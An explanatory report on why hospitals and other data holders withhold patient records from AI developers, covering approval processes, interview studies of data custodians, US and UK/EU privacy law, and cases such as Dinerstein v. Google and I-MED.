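# Why hospitals and other data-rich institutions withhold data from AI developers

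## What data do hospitals hold, and what do AI developers want from it?

Hospitals, health services, banks and publishers keep large stores of records that they made while doing other work. Companies and researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) want those records because AI models learn from examples. The developer shows a model many cases, compares its answers with the known ones and adjusts it to reduce the errors. The institutions often refuse access. Some agree only after years, for a price, or on terms that let an outsider consult the records but not train a model on them. A "data holder" is any institution that keeps records and can decide, alone or with others, who uses them. "Withholding" means refusing access, or limiting, delaying or pricing it so that a developer cannot train on the data.

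### What the records contain

Hospitals keep most of their information about a patient in the electronic health record (EHR), which includes diagnoses, tests, drugs, notes and visits. MIMIC-IV is a research database of these records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 180,733 patients and 431,231 hospital stays. A later release covers about 364,627 people, according to *M3* (2026), a paper on searching the database with language models.

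Much of MIMIC-IV consists of structured records, which are coded entries in tables, such as laboratory values, drug orders, moves between wards and billing codes. For intensive care stays, it also includes infusions and bedside observations. The database also has free-text notes, mainly discharge summaries and radiology reports. The hospital can bill up to 39 diagnoses for one stay, and Johnson and colleagues warn that billing staff have little reason to rank them by medical importance. A model trained to treat their order as a medical ranking would therefore partly learn billing practices.

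Hospitals also hold images, such as X-rays, CT scans and photographs of tissue under the microscope, and waveforms, which are measurements over time, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat (an electrocardiogram, or ECG). Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in *Health Data Platforms* that AI can gain more from these than from the written record. Doctors write the diagnoses and notes themselves and probably already use them fairly well, whereas a scan holds more detail than any doctor takes in. Scans also vary less between hospitals. A chest X-ray from India looks much like one from San Francisco, but hospitals differ in how they record diagnoses. Both researchers have a financial interest in the argument, because they co-founded and hold equity in Dandelion Health, a company that leases access to hospital data to AI developers.

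Some hospitals also hold genomes, the sequences of their patients' DNA. The National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) also counts insurance claims, social circumstances and measurements that patients record at home as health data.

Developers value all of this data far more when it includes outcomes, meaning what later happened to the patient. A model trained on scans labeled only with the radiologist's opinion can learn to imitate the radiologist, but if the label is the cancer that appeared three years later, the model can learn something the radiologist missed. Howard Chen, an imaging specialist at Cleveland Clinic, said in Tech Brew's *A 40 terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors* (2022) that with a historical record, "I know what really happened to the patient." *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* (2026) describes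 a hypothetical case in which researchers go through tens of thousands of old lung scans, find a pattern of change that a radiologist can barely see but that tends to precede aggressive cancer, and build software that flags it in new patients.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on a large academic hospital's records to predict which emergency patients would turn out to have a blocked coronary artery if tested. Doctors had tested only 38.3 percent of the patients in the top tenth of predicted risk. Within 30 days, 15.6 percent of the untested patients in the highest-risk group had a serious cardiac event, a rate high enough that clinical guidelines would have called for a test. The researchers could not have learned this from the records of the emergency visits alone, because those end when the patient goes home.

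Linking hospital records to patients' later outcomes takes extra work. Johnson and colleagues matched the Boston patients against the Massachusetts death registry by name, date of birth and social security number. The patient died in the hospital in 2.1 percent of stays and within a year in 24.6 percent, but the hospital's record of the stay provides only the first figure. The team then had to remove the identifying details used for the matching, so developers who receive only the stripped files cannot repeat it and need the hospital's cooperation as well as its data.

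### Running, testing and training

A developer may ask a hospital for permission to do any of three things, and public argument often confuses them.

Running a tool means using software to process a patient's data for that patient's care. An ambient scribe, for instance, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The model need not change. Testing means checking how well a finished model works on a hospital's patients. This matters because the performance of these systems varies from place to place and over time, as *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) points out. Training means using the records to change the model itself. The developer keeps the improved model and can sell it to other hospitals, including the first hospital's rivals.

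A hospital can grant one of these and refuse the rest. In January 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Healthcare, and the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) named AdventHealth among the first institutions to adopt it. OpenAI promised not to train its models on what the hospitals' staff enter, so the hospitals use the model on patient information while withholding that information from training. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the same distinction. It permits scribes for individual care, does not cover training new products, and tells hospitals to ensure that the supplier uses patient data only for the individual's care.

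Hospitals sometimes block AI tools. One American health system blocked an AI tool that helps doctors make decisions when it learned that a physician had typed in details from over 100 patients' records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026).

Contracts can blur the difference between using data to run an AI product and using it to train one. *Use Restrictions for AI in Health Care IT Contracts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Garfunkel Wild, warns that a clause letting a vendor use data to "improve their services" can implicitly grant training rights. Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio faces a class action over a similar issue. The plaintiffs allege that the hospital let Abridge, the maker of its AI scribe, take recordings of patients offsite and use them to improve Abridge's products, according to *Children's hospital sued for allegedly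 sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026).

Participants at a UK workshop described by Gilbert and colleagues reported that hospitals disagree about whether testing an AI product locally counts as research, routine care or something else. In a research study, one sponsor takes responsibility for a single data protection assessment, but in a local evaluation every hospital must complete its own.

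### Care, secondary use and the people who decide

These distinctions rest on an older one between care and secondary use. Secondary use is any use of health records other than the care of the patient they describe. Software that reads a woman's mammogram to help diagnose her is part of her care. A developer who collects thousands of pictures of moles to build a skin cancer detector is making secondary use of them, even if the detector later saves lives. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for patients and staff, treats a patient's consent as implied when AI helps with their own treatment, but calls training AI "a purpose beyond your individual care".

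UK and EU law also distinguishes the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. In an example from NHS England's *Identifying controllers and processors in health and care*, a hospital trust that buys a new records system and tells the supplier what to do with the files is the controller, and the supplier is the processor. But according to *Previously asked questions* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a supplier that uses the data to train its own model becomes a controller for that use. A supplier that asks to do this is therefore partly asking the hospital to accept a second controller.

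De-identification means removing or altering details so that records no longer readily point to a person. In MIMIC-IV, random numbers replace patient numbers, blanks replace names in the notes, and all of a patient's dates are shifted by the same amount, so a gap of nine days between two tests is still nine days. These changes follow a US rule that lists 18 identifiers to remove. Removing the obvious details is not always enough. NHS England gives the example of a very young child with a rare disease in a known local area, whom a reader might recognise without a name, especially if the child had been in the news.

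Several parties have a say in all this, and their powers differ a good deal:

- Patients in England can decline a scribe at an appointment and can ask that their information not go to secondary uses. One patient's objection removes one record; it does not stop a project.
- Clinicians choose whether to use an approved tool, and may switch it off for a sensitive conversation. They cannot commit the hospital's data, as the physician with the 100 records found out.
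- The hospital, as controller, usually makes the main decision, through its data protection staff, lawyers and executives.
- Records vendors are processors on paper but can hold a practical veto. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that storage contracts often charge hospitals a high fee per image to retrieve their own scans.
- The state can order hospitals to hand data over, or set up a gatekeeper. In England a developer whose staff might be able to identify patients must apply to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which weighs the public interest and asks whether each item of information is necessary.

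A hospital also has the most power over its data before sharing it. NHS England describes a regional planning project in which family doctors and hospitals may choose whether to contribute records but have no say over what happens to them afterwards. A hospital that foresees this has a reason to resist at the start.

### How hospitals withhold

The simplest way to withhold data is to refuse outright to share it. Another common way is to restrict access to insiders. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer began their heart attack project, they taught at the same university, but only one of them could see the records, because he was formally employed by an affiliated hospital. Any analyst who helped also had to be employed by the hospital. They blame these rules in large part for the eight years the work took, though they concede in a footnote that a good share of the blame is their own.

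Long approval delays can end a project that no one has refused, because research grants expire. A workshop reported by Gilbert and colleagues looked at three trials of AI products across several UK hospitals. Each hospital used its own forms and interpreted the law in its own way, and some AI companies had created a job just to handle the paperwork. In some cases, the safety reviewers were waiting for data protection approval while the data protection reviewers were waiting for the safety review. One participant had found it easier to run a first-in-human drug study than to evaluate an AI product already on the market.

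Other hospitals give people access to their records but limit what they can do with them. Wang, Bao and colleagues write in *Privacy-Preserving EHR Transformation with Mathematical Guarantees* (2026) that many hospitals give even their own researchers only a restricted query interface or a closed workspace, and that outside collaborators often see only summaries. A query interface can report how many patients over 60 came back within a month of surgery, but a developer cannot train a useful model on that total. Some arrangements allow more. For *Weight-loss dynamics with tirzepatide versus semaglutide* (2026), a study of two obesity drugs, researchers analysed de-identified patient records inside secure data environments, which are computer systems that let approved users work on records without taking copies away.

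Price also limits access. Dandelion leases access to data rather than selling it, and developers who cannot pay get none. An exclusive sale is more restrictive, because only one buyer can use the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say that technology companies investing in medical data aim to monopolise it, though this claim calls for some caution because they founded a competing business.

Some data is missing or hard to use even though no one decided to withhold it. The ECGs for the heart attack project existed only as PDF images, so the team had to write code to turn the lines back into numbers. Many hospitals overwrite old data because they believe they are short of storage. The effect on developers is much the same as if hospitals had refused access, and complaints about "locked" hospital data tend to mix these cases with deliberate withholding.

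There are five main possible explanations for why a hospital withholds data. The first is legal risk, since sharing may break privacy law or bring a lawsuit. The second is loss of control. Epstein and Tschider's *We Need to Do More with Hospitals' Data* raises the worry that a company such as Google could sell access to hospital records or combine them with its own data on consumers. The third is that the hospital pays to prepare the data while most of the benefit goes to others. The fourth is competition, and the National Academy of Medicine reports that health systems hesitate to share with industry for fear of losing their advantage. The fifth is bargaining, where the hospital would share but is holding out for better terms. These might include a stake in the product, which Mondaq's *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation* (2026) discusses.

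These five explanations predict different behaviour. A hospital that fears the law should become more willing to share its records once it has a lawful way to de-identify them, and one that is holding out for better terms should agree when the offer improves. A hospital's stated motives are weaker evidence than its behaviour, because patient privacy is a respectable reason to give whichever explanation is true.

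## How do institutions decide whether to share, and how often do they refuse?

Evidence about these decisions is limited and comes mostly from interviews with people who help make them. *A systematic literature review of researchers’ and healthcare professionals’ attitudes* (2020) covered 18 studies, only one of which focused on data custodians, the staff who look after an institution's records and handle requests for them. Several more have appeared since, but most are small, and most of their participants work at institutions that already share data.

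### What decision-makers report

Jackson, Kaplan and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 24 informatics leaders, who oversee clinical data systems, at 22 US health care organisations for *Ethical Dimensions of Clinical Data Sharing by U.S. Health Care Organizations* (2025). The organisations shared data with many types of recipient for varied reasons, and their approval processes differed widely. Most relied on de-identification under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They did not make their policies readily available, told the public little about what they shared and gave individual patients little control over it. The leaders worried about what the vendors of their records systems did with clinical data. The organisations had not changed their practices in the year after the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, possibly because the ruling raised the risks of a leaked pregnancy record more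 for patients than for hospitals.

Kaplan told the reporter Stacey Kusterbeck that some of the people in charge of data sharing did not know whether their organisation had a policy on it. Most of the organisations had no specific policy for sharing clinical data with outsiders, including companies. Without such a policy, the answer a developer gets may depend a good deal on who handles the request.

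Hospital leaders and patients disagree about how much protection de-identification gives. Lu, Hu and colleagues (*We Need Granular Sharing of De-Identified Data*, 2026) interviewed 16 leaders at five academic institutions and surveyed 523 patients who had tried a mock-up website for choosing which de-identified data to share, and with whom. The leaders generally saw such data as low risk, and their institutions typically used it without asking patients again. Patients were less sure that the data could not be traced back to them. Fewer than 40 percent would share pregnancy-related information with companies, non-profits or government agencies. Both groups liked transparency, but the leaders saw it as a way to inform patients, while many patients wanted it to guard against misuse, for instance by insurers.

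The leaders also feared that if patients could pick and choose, the remaining data would be biased, and so would any AI trained on it. At one institution, only 0.25 percent of patients had opted out of research, but this is weak reassurance because institutions that allowed patients to opt out often did not tell them so. The leaders expected patients with low health literacy to avoid the website, yet in the survey, more health-literate patients were more likely to say they would not use it. Overall, 85 percent said they would use it, but the question was hypothetical and concerned a prototype, and Lu and colleagues do not treat the figure as a forecast.

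In *Organizational Factors in Clinical Data Sharing for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Youssef, Ng and colleagues (2023) asked directly about AI in interviews with 27 leaders from 18 organisations, including academic health centres, government bodies, non-profits and two private companies. Privacy was the main concern, largely because a failure could bring liability and damage the organisation's reputation. Academic centres were especially cautious. A privacy expert at one of them wanted assurance that the hospital could get its data back if it moved to another vendor. Money and the fear of missing out on research that peer institutions had joined both helped to overcome reluctance. One leader complained that an appeal to the public good does not cover the cost of preparing data.

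For *Benefits and risks of health data reuse for healthcare providers*, Stark, Schorr and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 German experts, six of them from healthcare providers. Besides liability and loss of control, the experts described a fear that outside analysis would expose treatment errors, unnecessary procedures or even fraud. One gave the example of a hospital that has to stop offering an operation it performs too rarely, after research links low numbers to poor results. The experts thought providers deserved protection against misleading analysis but should generally have to accept accurate findings.

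Varhol, Robinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 custodians at nine Australian organisations for *Attitudes towards data access and sharing health data for research*. Most of the experienced custodians were keen to share and often named their own management as the obstacle. They described executives who did not know the datasets well, worried about reputation and were territorial about the data. The interviews took place in 2022 and covered research in general, so they may understate how much executives now think about AI.

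The largest survey also found willing staff but little actual sharing. Ye, Ma and Abuhashish (2025), in *The Collaborations among Healthcare Systems, Research Institutions, and Industry on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from 5,142 clinicians at 2,135 Chinese hospitals. Of these clinicians, 89 percent said they could contribute image data to AI collaborations. The most popular arrangement, preferred by 55 percent, was to share data free in return for joint papers or patents. Yet 84 percent had never worked with a company or research institution. They most often blamed missing industry standards (65 percent) and missing legal guidelines (63 percent). The answers come from a white paper released in March 2019, before the current generation of AI, and most respondents had no power to release their hospital's data.

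Newer surveys of senior management tend to ask about adopting AI rather than supplying data for it. Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, surveyed 36 US research institutions, many of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 94 percent of the institutions, and 53 percent named data security as a primary concern. If the same people decide on requests for training data, they probably have the same concern there.

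### How a request moves through a hospital

Suppose a company wants 200,000 chest scans, with the radiologists' reports and any later cancer diagnoses, to train a detector. Hospitals have no standard procedure for this, and the order of the steps varies. At a large American academic hospital it might go roughly like this:

1. The company finds a doctor or researcher inside the hospital who wants the project to happen. The director of a non-profit told Youssef and colleagues that partnerships with such internal champions have a better chance of getting past the bureaucracy.
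2. The champion files the papers. The University of Michigan asks for a project overview, details of the data, a draft budget and the ethics application. It also wants every approved version of the consent form from the years when the data was collected. All this comes before anyone negotiates a contract.
3. The legal office checks what those forms, and any funder's terms, allow. An old form that promised academic use only could rule out years of scans.
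4. The ethics board decides whether the project counts as research on human subjects. Most institutions in Lu and colleagues' study did not require board approval when their own researchers used de-identified data in-house. For outsiders, one leader said, the hospital wants a data use agreement and approval from the outsider's own ethics board.
5. The privacy officer decides what has to come out of the records. If that includes all the dates, the developer can no longer tell which scans came three years before a diagnosis.
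6. IT staff find the scans, link them to the diagnoses and strip out the identifiers. They may have no formal veto, but they do have a queue.
7. Some hospitals add a committee for companies. Michigan Medicine's *As Hospitals Walk Tightrope of Patient Data Sharing* describes one that must review, approve and track every project that shares patient data or specimens with industry. WashU, the university in St. Louis, and its hospital partner BJC have had a similar rule since January 2022 for de-identified data that companies want for product development.
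8. Contract staff negotiate the price, the permitted uses and the rights to the finished model. Then an executive signs, or does not.

Academic requesters can face fewer requirements than companies. The University of Michigan's *Data & Biospecimen Sharing* page lists a data sharing agreement and an entry in the university's proposal system as requirements for academics. A company that wants individual patients' data also needs the release committee's approval. Michigan patients can refuse to let their records go to industry and still let the university use them for its own research.

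The Australian custodians said they answered simple requests quickly, but complex ones could take up to 12 months, and one described waits of more than two years for data that passed through a state health department. Two government organisations had a faster track for requests from ministers, so at least some of the delay comes from how they prioritise requests. For *What are the bottlenecks to health data sharing in Switzerland?*, Ormond, Bavamian and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on data sharing, including lawyers, data protection officers and researchers. Most said that moving the data was easy but the procedures around it were slow and confusing. Shared contract templates had helped a good deal.

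Nearly everyone on the list can stop or delay the project, and few gain much if it succeeds. The champion may get a publication, and the executive may get revenue or a useful product. The privacy officer gets more work and takes the blame if data leaks. None of the interview studies measured these incentives, but they follow fairly directly from each person's job.

A long chain of approvals can also block many projects without anyone being hostile. If six offices each independently approved 90 percent of requests, only 53 percent would get through all six (0.9⁶). Real offices consult each other, so the true figure would differ, but adding reviewers still tends to lower it. The same problem can arise within a committee whose members must all agree. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of people who sit on committees controlling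 access to genomic data, found that 41 percent of the committees required a unanimous decision. It also found that 71 percent of members said their job description did not explicitly include the work.

Commercial deals sometimes skip much of the review process. Jackson told Kusterbeck that ethics boards examine academic research far more strictly than other sharing, and that a hospital can sell de-identified data to a drug company without formal ethics review. One participant in his study, however, worked at an institution whose board routinely reviewed every outside request.

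Cole, Sengupta and colleagues, in *Ten principles for data sharing and commercialization*, want academic hospitals to set up a data sharing review committee, preferably with patients on it. They drew up their principles after discussions with staff from many institutions:

- Sharing must serve the hospital's missions of care, education and research.
- Payment should reflect the hospital's work and expertise, and the hospital should not merely sell data for profit.
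- The recipient gets only the data the project needs.
- Agreements are non-exclusive, limited in time and revocable.
- The recipient does not own the data and cannot resell it.
- The recipient must not try to re-identify patients.
- The recipient needs explicit permission to combine the data with other datasets.
- Patients and others affected can find out what the data is for.
- Staff and institutions disclose and manage their conflicts of interest.
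- A representative body oversees the decisions.

An AI developer could accept most of these. Revocability is harder, because deleting the scans does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The rule on payment also conflicts with what some hospitals do. Jackson and colleagues heard about data sales for corporate research and about contracts with aggregators, which pool records from many institutions and control access to them. Cole and colleagues disclose some commercial ties. One works part-time for Amazon, and another advises a company that pays his employer in equity.

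### Why the refusal rate is unknown

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often hospitals turn AI developers down. Calculating one would require a list of requests and their outcomes, which hospitals rarely keep, let alone publish. Some of the German experts proposed a mandatory public register of requests, including rejected ones, with the decision and reasons for each.

Even with a register, someone would have to decide what counts as a refusal. Suppose a hospital receives ten requests. It approves four, formally rejects two, and answers one with summary tables that are useless for training. The other three developers give up after waiting a year. The hospital could truthfully report a refusal rate of 20 percent, even though six of the ten developers got nothing they could train on. Official waiting times can also mislead. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health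 records* warns that "access times" often run only to the approval of a proposal, and the data may arrive much later.

The term "sharing" is also ambiguous, as Schreiber, Koppel and Kaplan (2024) point out in *What Do We Mean by Sharing of Patient Data?* The leaders whom Jackson and colleagues interviewed used it for anything from public health reporting to selling records. Two hospitals could both truthfully say they share data even if only one has ever let a company train a model on it.

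Successful deals are also hard to count, because the contracts are usually secret. Jackson said most of the terms seemed fairly ethical to him, but "the secrecy of it bothered me." A developer that a hospital has rejected often cannot find out whether a competitor got the same data, or on what terms. A hospital can also accept one firm and reject another in the same month if its committee judges company projects one at a time, as Michigan's does.

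The interview studies cannot show how often institutions refuse, because the institutions most likely to refuse are the least likely to take part. Youssef and colleagues chose organisations that already shared data. They identified 78 people at 52 organisations and interviewed 27 people from 18. Few integrated health systems or private data brokers responded.

The closest figures to a refusal rate come from people who ask for data. Ye and colleagues also report on 120 surveys from Chinese research institutions. A third of these researchers had obtained no valuable data from their collaborations with hospitals, and only 6 percent had obtained data on more than ten thousand patients. These figures don't measure refusals either, because some of the researchers had never collaborated with a hospital and others may have received poor data.

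### What stated reasons can prove

The 27 leaders talked mostly about privacy, which is good evidence that privacy comes up when hospitals discuss sharing, but much weaker evidence that it decides the outcome. Privacy is a respectable reason to give, and some of the leaders may not know the real reason for a decision.

People mostly attribute the less flattering motives to others. A German provider said that many physicians were afraid of having their mistakes uncovered. Panellists in *Sensing the (digital) pulse*, a Swiss report, said that some holders might refuse data because they would not automatically become co-authors. A bioinformatician in Ormond and colleagues' study came closest to admitting such a motive, saying that academics compete to publish first, that whoever owns the best data has an advantage, and that "we" had probably built the barriers to sharing over time for that reason.

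Comparing a hospital's decisions can help test its stated reasons for refusing, but the results are easy to misread. A hospital may be sincere in citing privacy when it refuses to give a company de-identified records that its own researchers use freely. One leader told Lu and colleagues that in-house researchers work in a closed system and cannot download the data. A company with its own copy could combine it with other information and perhaps identify patients. The privacy explanation looks weaker if the company offers to work inside the closed system and the hospital still refuses.

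Sincere reasons for withholding data can also be wrong. The National Academy of Medicine's *Statement of the Health Care Executives* (2020) reports that some executives hesitated to let patients read their own records online because they feared patients would feel overwhelmed. The OpenNotes project gave patients access to their doctors' notes anyway, and the experience dispelled that fear.

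## How much legal risk does a hospital run by sharing?

Legal risk is easier to check than the other explanations for withholding, because statutes, court rulings and many settlements are public. US hospitals can lawfully give an AI developer much of what it asks for, although a careful lawyer can still find reasons to hesitate. Hospitals that have paid large sums over patient data mostly did so for reasons other than sharing it with AI developers, such as hacked databases and advertising trackers on their websites.

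### What US law allows

HIPAA protects health information that identifies a patient, or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. It binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient. Most other uses require the patient's written authorization, according to *Use of PHI for Non-Patient Purposes*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Hart. A hospital can rarely collect signatures from 200,000 past patients, so it looks for a way to share data that doesn't require them.

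| Route | What the developer can receive | Patient's authorization | What the hospital can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification by removing 18 identifiers | Records with years but no exact dates | Not needed | Any price |
| De-identification by expert determination | Whatever the expert finds carries a "very small" risk | Not needed | Any price |
| Limited data set | Records with dates, towns and ZIP codes but no names or other direct identifiers | Not needed for research | The cost of preparing and sending the data |
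| Work as a business associate | Identifiable records, for work on the hospital's behalf | Not needed | Nothing; the hospital pays the company |
| Authorization | Whatever the patient agrees to | Needed | Any price, if the form mentions the payment |

Once a hospital has properly de-identified its records, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with them. HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to de-identify records properly.

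Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, all dates except the year, and most places smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. A hospital can follow this list without hiring a statistician, but the developer loses detail, such as how many weeks passed between two scans taken in the same year.

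The list is strict about dates and places because together they can identify people. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent of US residents. With the full date of birth and the five-digit ZIP code, the figure rises to more than half. Anyone with a voter roll, which gives names alongside such details, could then match some patients to their diagnoses.

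Expert determination is more flexible. Someone with statistical expertise studies the data, considers what else the recipient could combine it with, and documents why the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The expert might leave in exact dates and coarsen ages instead. The same file may be safe with a small university team but unsafe with a company that holds location data from millions of phones. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to have any particular qualification, so the hospital relies on a judgment that a regulator could later dispute.

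A limited data set keeps more detail but remains protected information. The hospital may release it only for research, public health or health care operations, under an agreement that forbids the recipient from identifying patients. HIPAA also allows researchers to use identifiable records without authorization if an ethics board approves.

A business associate is a company that handles records on the hospital's behalf, such as the supplier of an AI scribe. It may use the records only as its contract and the federal privacy rules allow (*45 CFR § 164.502*, 2019), and it needs the hospital's permission to de-identify them. Business associates have been directly liable for some violations since a 2013 rule, *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules*.

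Lawyers disagree more about whether AI training fits these rules than about the rules themselves. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care*, a vendor that trains its own product on identifiable records needs a strong case that this counts as part of the hospital's operations. The regulations count quality improvement as operations, but only if producing generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose of the resulting studies. A model that the vendor means to sell to every hospital in the country is a poor fit for that provision. The law firm Morgan Lewis calls the question fact-specific in *Feeding the Machine* (2026). In *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), the same firm advises against using protected information to train general-purpose models at all.

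A hospital may not sell identifiable records without authorization, and the law firm Dickinson Wright points out that "sale" includes leases, licences and other access agreements. Payment in kind counts too. When the hospital shares these records for research, it may recover only its costs, including labour and materials. Because these limits apply to identifiable records, a hospital can take shares in a developer's company in exchange for de-identified records, but the same deal for a limited data set could be an illegal sale.

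### What UK and EU law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it have no equivalent of the 18 identifiers. Records fall outside these laws only if nobody has a means of identifying the person that they are reasonably likely to use. A hospital that replaces names with codes but keeps the key is therefore still covered. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data may fall outside EU data protection law for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. That helps developers, but the body that collected the data must still tell the people it came from who will receive it.

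If the records are personal data, a hospital that wants to let a developer train on them has several things to settle:

- It needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or a task in the public interest.
- It needs a further condition under Article 9, because the law gives health data special protection. Explicit consent is one such condition, and scientific research with safeguards is another.
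- It usually has to complete a data protection impact assessment, since large-scale use of health records is likely to pose a high risk.
- In England it must also satisfy the separate common-law duty of confidentiality, through consent, an overriding public interest or the approval process that the Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on.

Consent is therefore one option among several. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research, though not all product development qualifies. The finished model can also raise legal problems. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators may in some cases order its deletion.

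The maximum fine in the UK is £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and in the EU it is €20 million or 4 percent. HIPAA's civil penalties are capped at roughly $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision. In Britain's best-known case, the regulator found against the Royal Free hospital over its deal with DeepMind but did not fine it, and a later claim on behalf of patients, *Prismall v. Google*, failed.

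### Dinerstein v. Google

In December 2016 the University of Chicago agreed to give Google the records of every adult who had used its hospital's inpatient, outpatient or emergency services between January 2010 and June 2016. Google used them to train models that predict events such as readmissions. In return, Chicago received a permanent licence to use the trained models for its own non-commercial research. The files held diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory values and vital signs. According to the trial court's opinion, *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), they also held dates of service and free-text notes, which the University of California, San Francisco, left out of the records it supplied for the same study.

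Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015 with a phone that had Google apps on it, sued on behalf of all the patients. He argued that Google could compare the dates in the records with location data showing who had entered which hospital building and when, though he did not allege that it had done so. He also argued that the hospital had not properly removed identifying details from the notes. One of the university's informatics officers had said at a Google conference in 2017 that protecting patients in free text means changing details such as their age, yet the agreement with Google included patients' ages.

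HIPAA does not let patients sue, so Dinerstein relied on state law. His main claim was that the hospital had broken promises in its admission form and privacy notice, including one to follow federal law.

Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the case in September 2020, but she accepted much of Dinerstein's argument. The records kept exact dates, so they could not meet the safe harbor standard, and Dinerstein alleged that no expert had properly cleared them. She found it plausible that they were still protected information and that the licence counted as payment. On that view, the hospital had sold its patients' records without permission. The university objected that a sale normally involves money, but HIPAA's definition is broader. The hospital had also weakened its position in its privacy notice, where it promised to get written permission for any sale and left out HIPAA's exception for research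 at cost.

Dinerstein lost because he could not show that the breach had cost him money. He argued that part of his payment for treatment was for confidentiality, and that the hospital owed him a royalty. The judge rejected the overpayment theory as too vague and found no property right in his records that could support a royalty. His invasion of privacy claim also failed. He tried to recast it as a breach of medical confidentiality. Courts in Vermont and Connecticut allow patients to sue over such a breach, but no Illinois court had done so.

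The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in July 2023 for a different reason. It held that Dinerstein lacked standing because he had not shown the concrete injury that federal courts require to hear a case. A broken promise without harm was not enough, according to a summary of the ruling by the legal research service Midpage (*Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC*, 2023). The risk that Google might one day identify him was not enough either, since its contract forbade this and he had not alleged that it had tried. Pallmeyer had found standing on the contract claim but called it a close call. Between the two rulings, the Supreme Court tightened the test for standing in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which the appeals court cited.

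In the class action against Google and the University of Chicago Medical Center, the appeals court changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. It therefore never decided whether the exchange was an illegal sale, which makes the ruling narrower than the "major win for privacy compliance officers" that Morgan Lewis described in *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023). HHS does not need standing and could still penalise another hospital for a similar deal. Patients might also do better in state courts, which are not bound by the federal standing rule.

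### The cases that cost hospitals money

Hospitals have paid more over legal claims about ordinary website tools, such as tracking pixels, than over claims about AI training. A tracking pixel is a piece of code, often from Meta or Google, that sends the company information about a visitor's device and the pages they open. On a hospital site, those pages might concern cancer or an appointment with a psychiatrist. Patients have argued that hospitals using these pixels disclosed their medical interests to advertisers, and many hospitals have settled without admitting fault.

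| Organisation | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | Gave Google records to train predictive models | Suit dismissed, no damages |
| I-MED, Australia | Gave scans to an AI developer without patients' consent | Inquiry closed, no penalty |
| Mass General Brigham and Dana-Farber | Used tracking tools on websites | $18.4 million settlement (2022) |
| Advocate Aurora Health | Used tracking tools | $12.2 million settlement (2023) |
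| Kaiser Permanente | Used tracking tools | Settlement of up to $47.5 million (2025) |
| Anthem, a US insurer | Hackers stole data on almost 79 million people | $16 million to HHS (2018) and a $115 million class settlement |
| Advanced, an NHS software supplier | Suffered a ransomware attack | £3.07 million fine (2025) |

The sums are small per person. Kaiser had notified about 13.4 million people, so its settlement comes to at most about $3.50 each. But hospitals care about the total, and they pay legal fees on top of it.

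AI scribes may cost hospitals more than research deals, because they record identifiable conversations. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over its use of Abridge, the same scribe as in the Dayton Children's Hospital case. He alleged that Sharp had recorded consultations without consent and that his notes falsely stated he had agreed. California law allows damages of $5,000 for each illegal recording, and plaintiffs need not prove a financial loss, the requirement that defeated Dinerstein. He estimated that Sharp had recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 per patient, damages would exceed $500 million, although class actions usually settle for a small fraction of the theoretical maximum.

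Giving a vendor the right to train on recordings can increase this exposure. Under California's wiretapping law, some courts treat a software company as an extension of its customer if the company can use a recording only on the customer's behalf. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let a case proceed partly because Google allegedly could use customer service calls to improve its own AI. A hospital that gives its scribe vendor permission to train may therefore weaken its own defence.

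Australia's I-MED case directly concerned training data. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED, which operates 250 radiology clinics, gave fewer than 30 million imaging studies and a similar volume of reports to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. It did not tell patients or ask for their consent. After press reports in September 2024, the attorney-general and the Greens raised concerns, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*, and the privacy regulator began inquiries.

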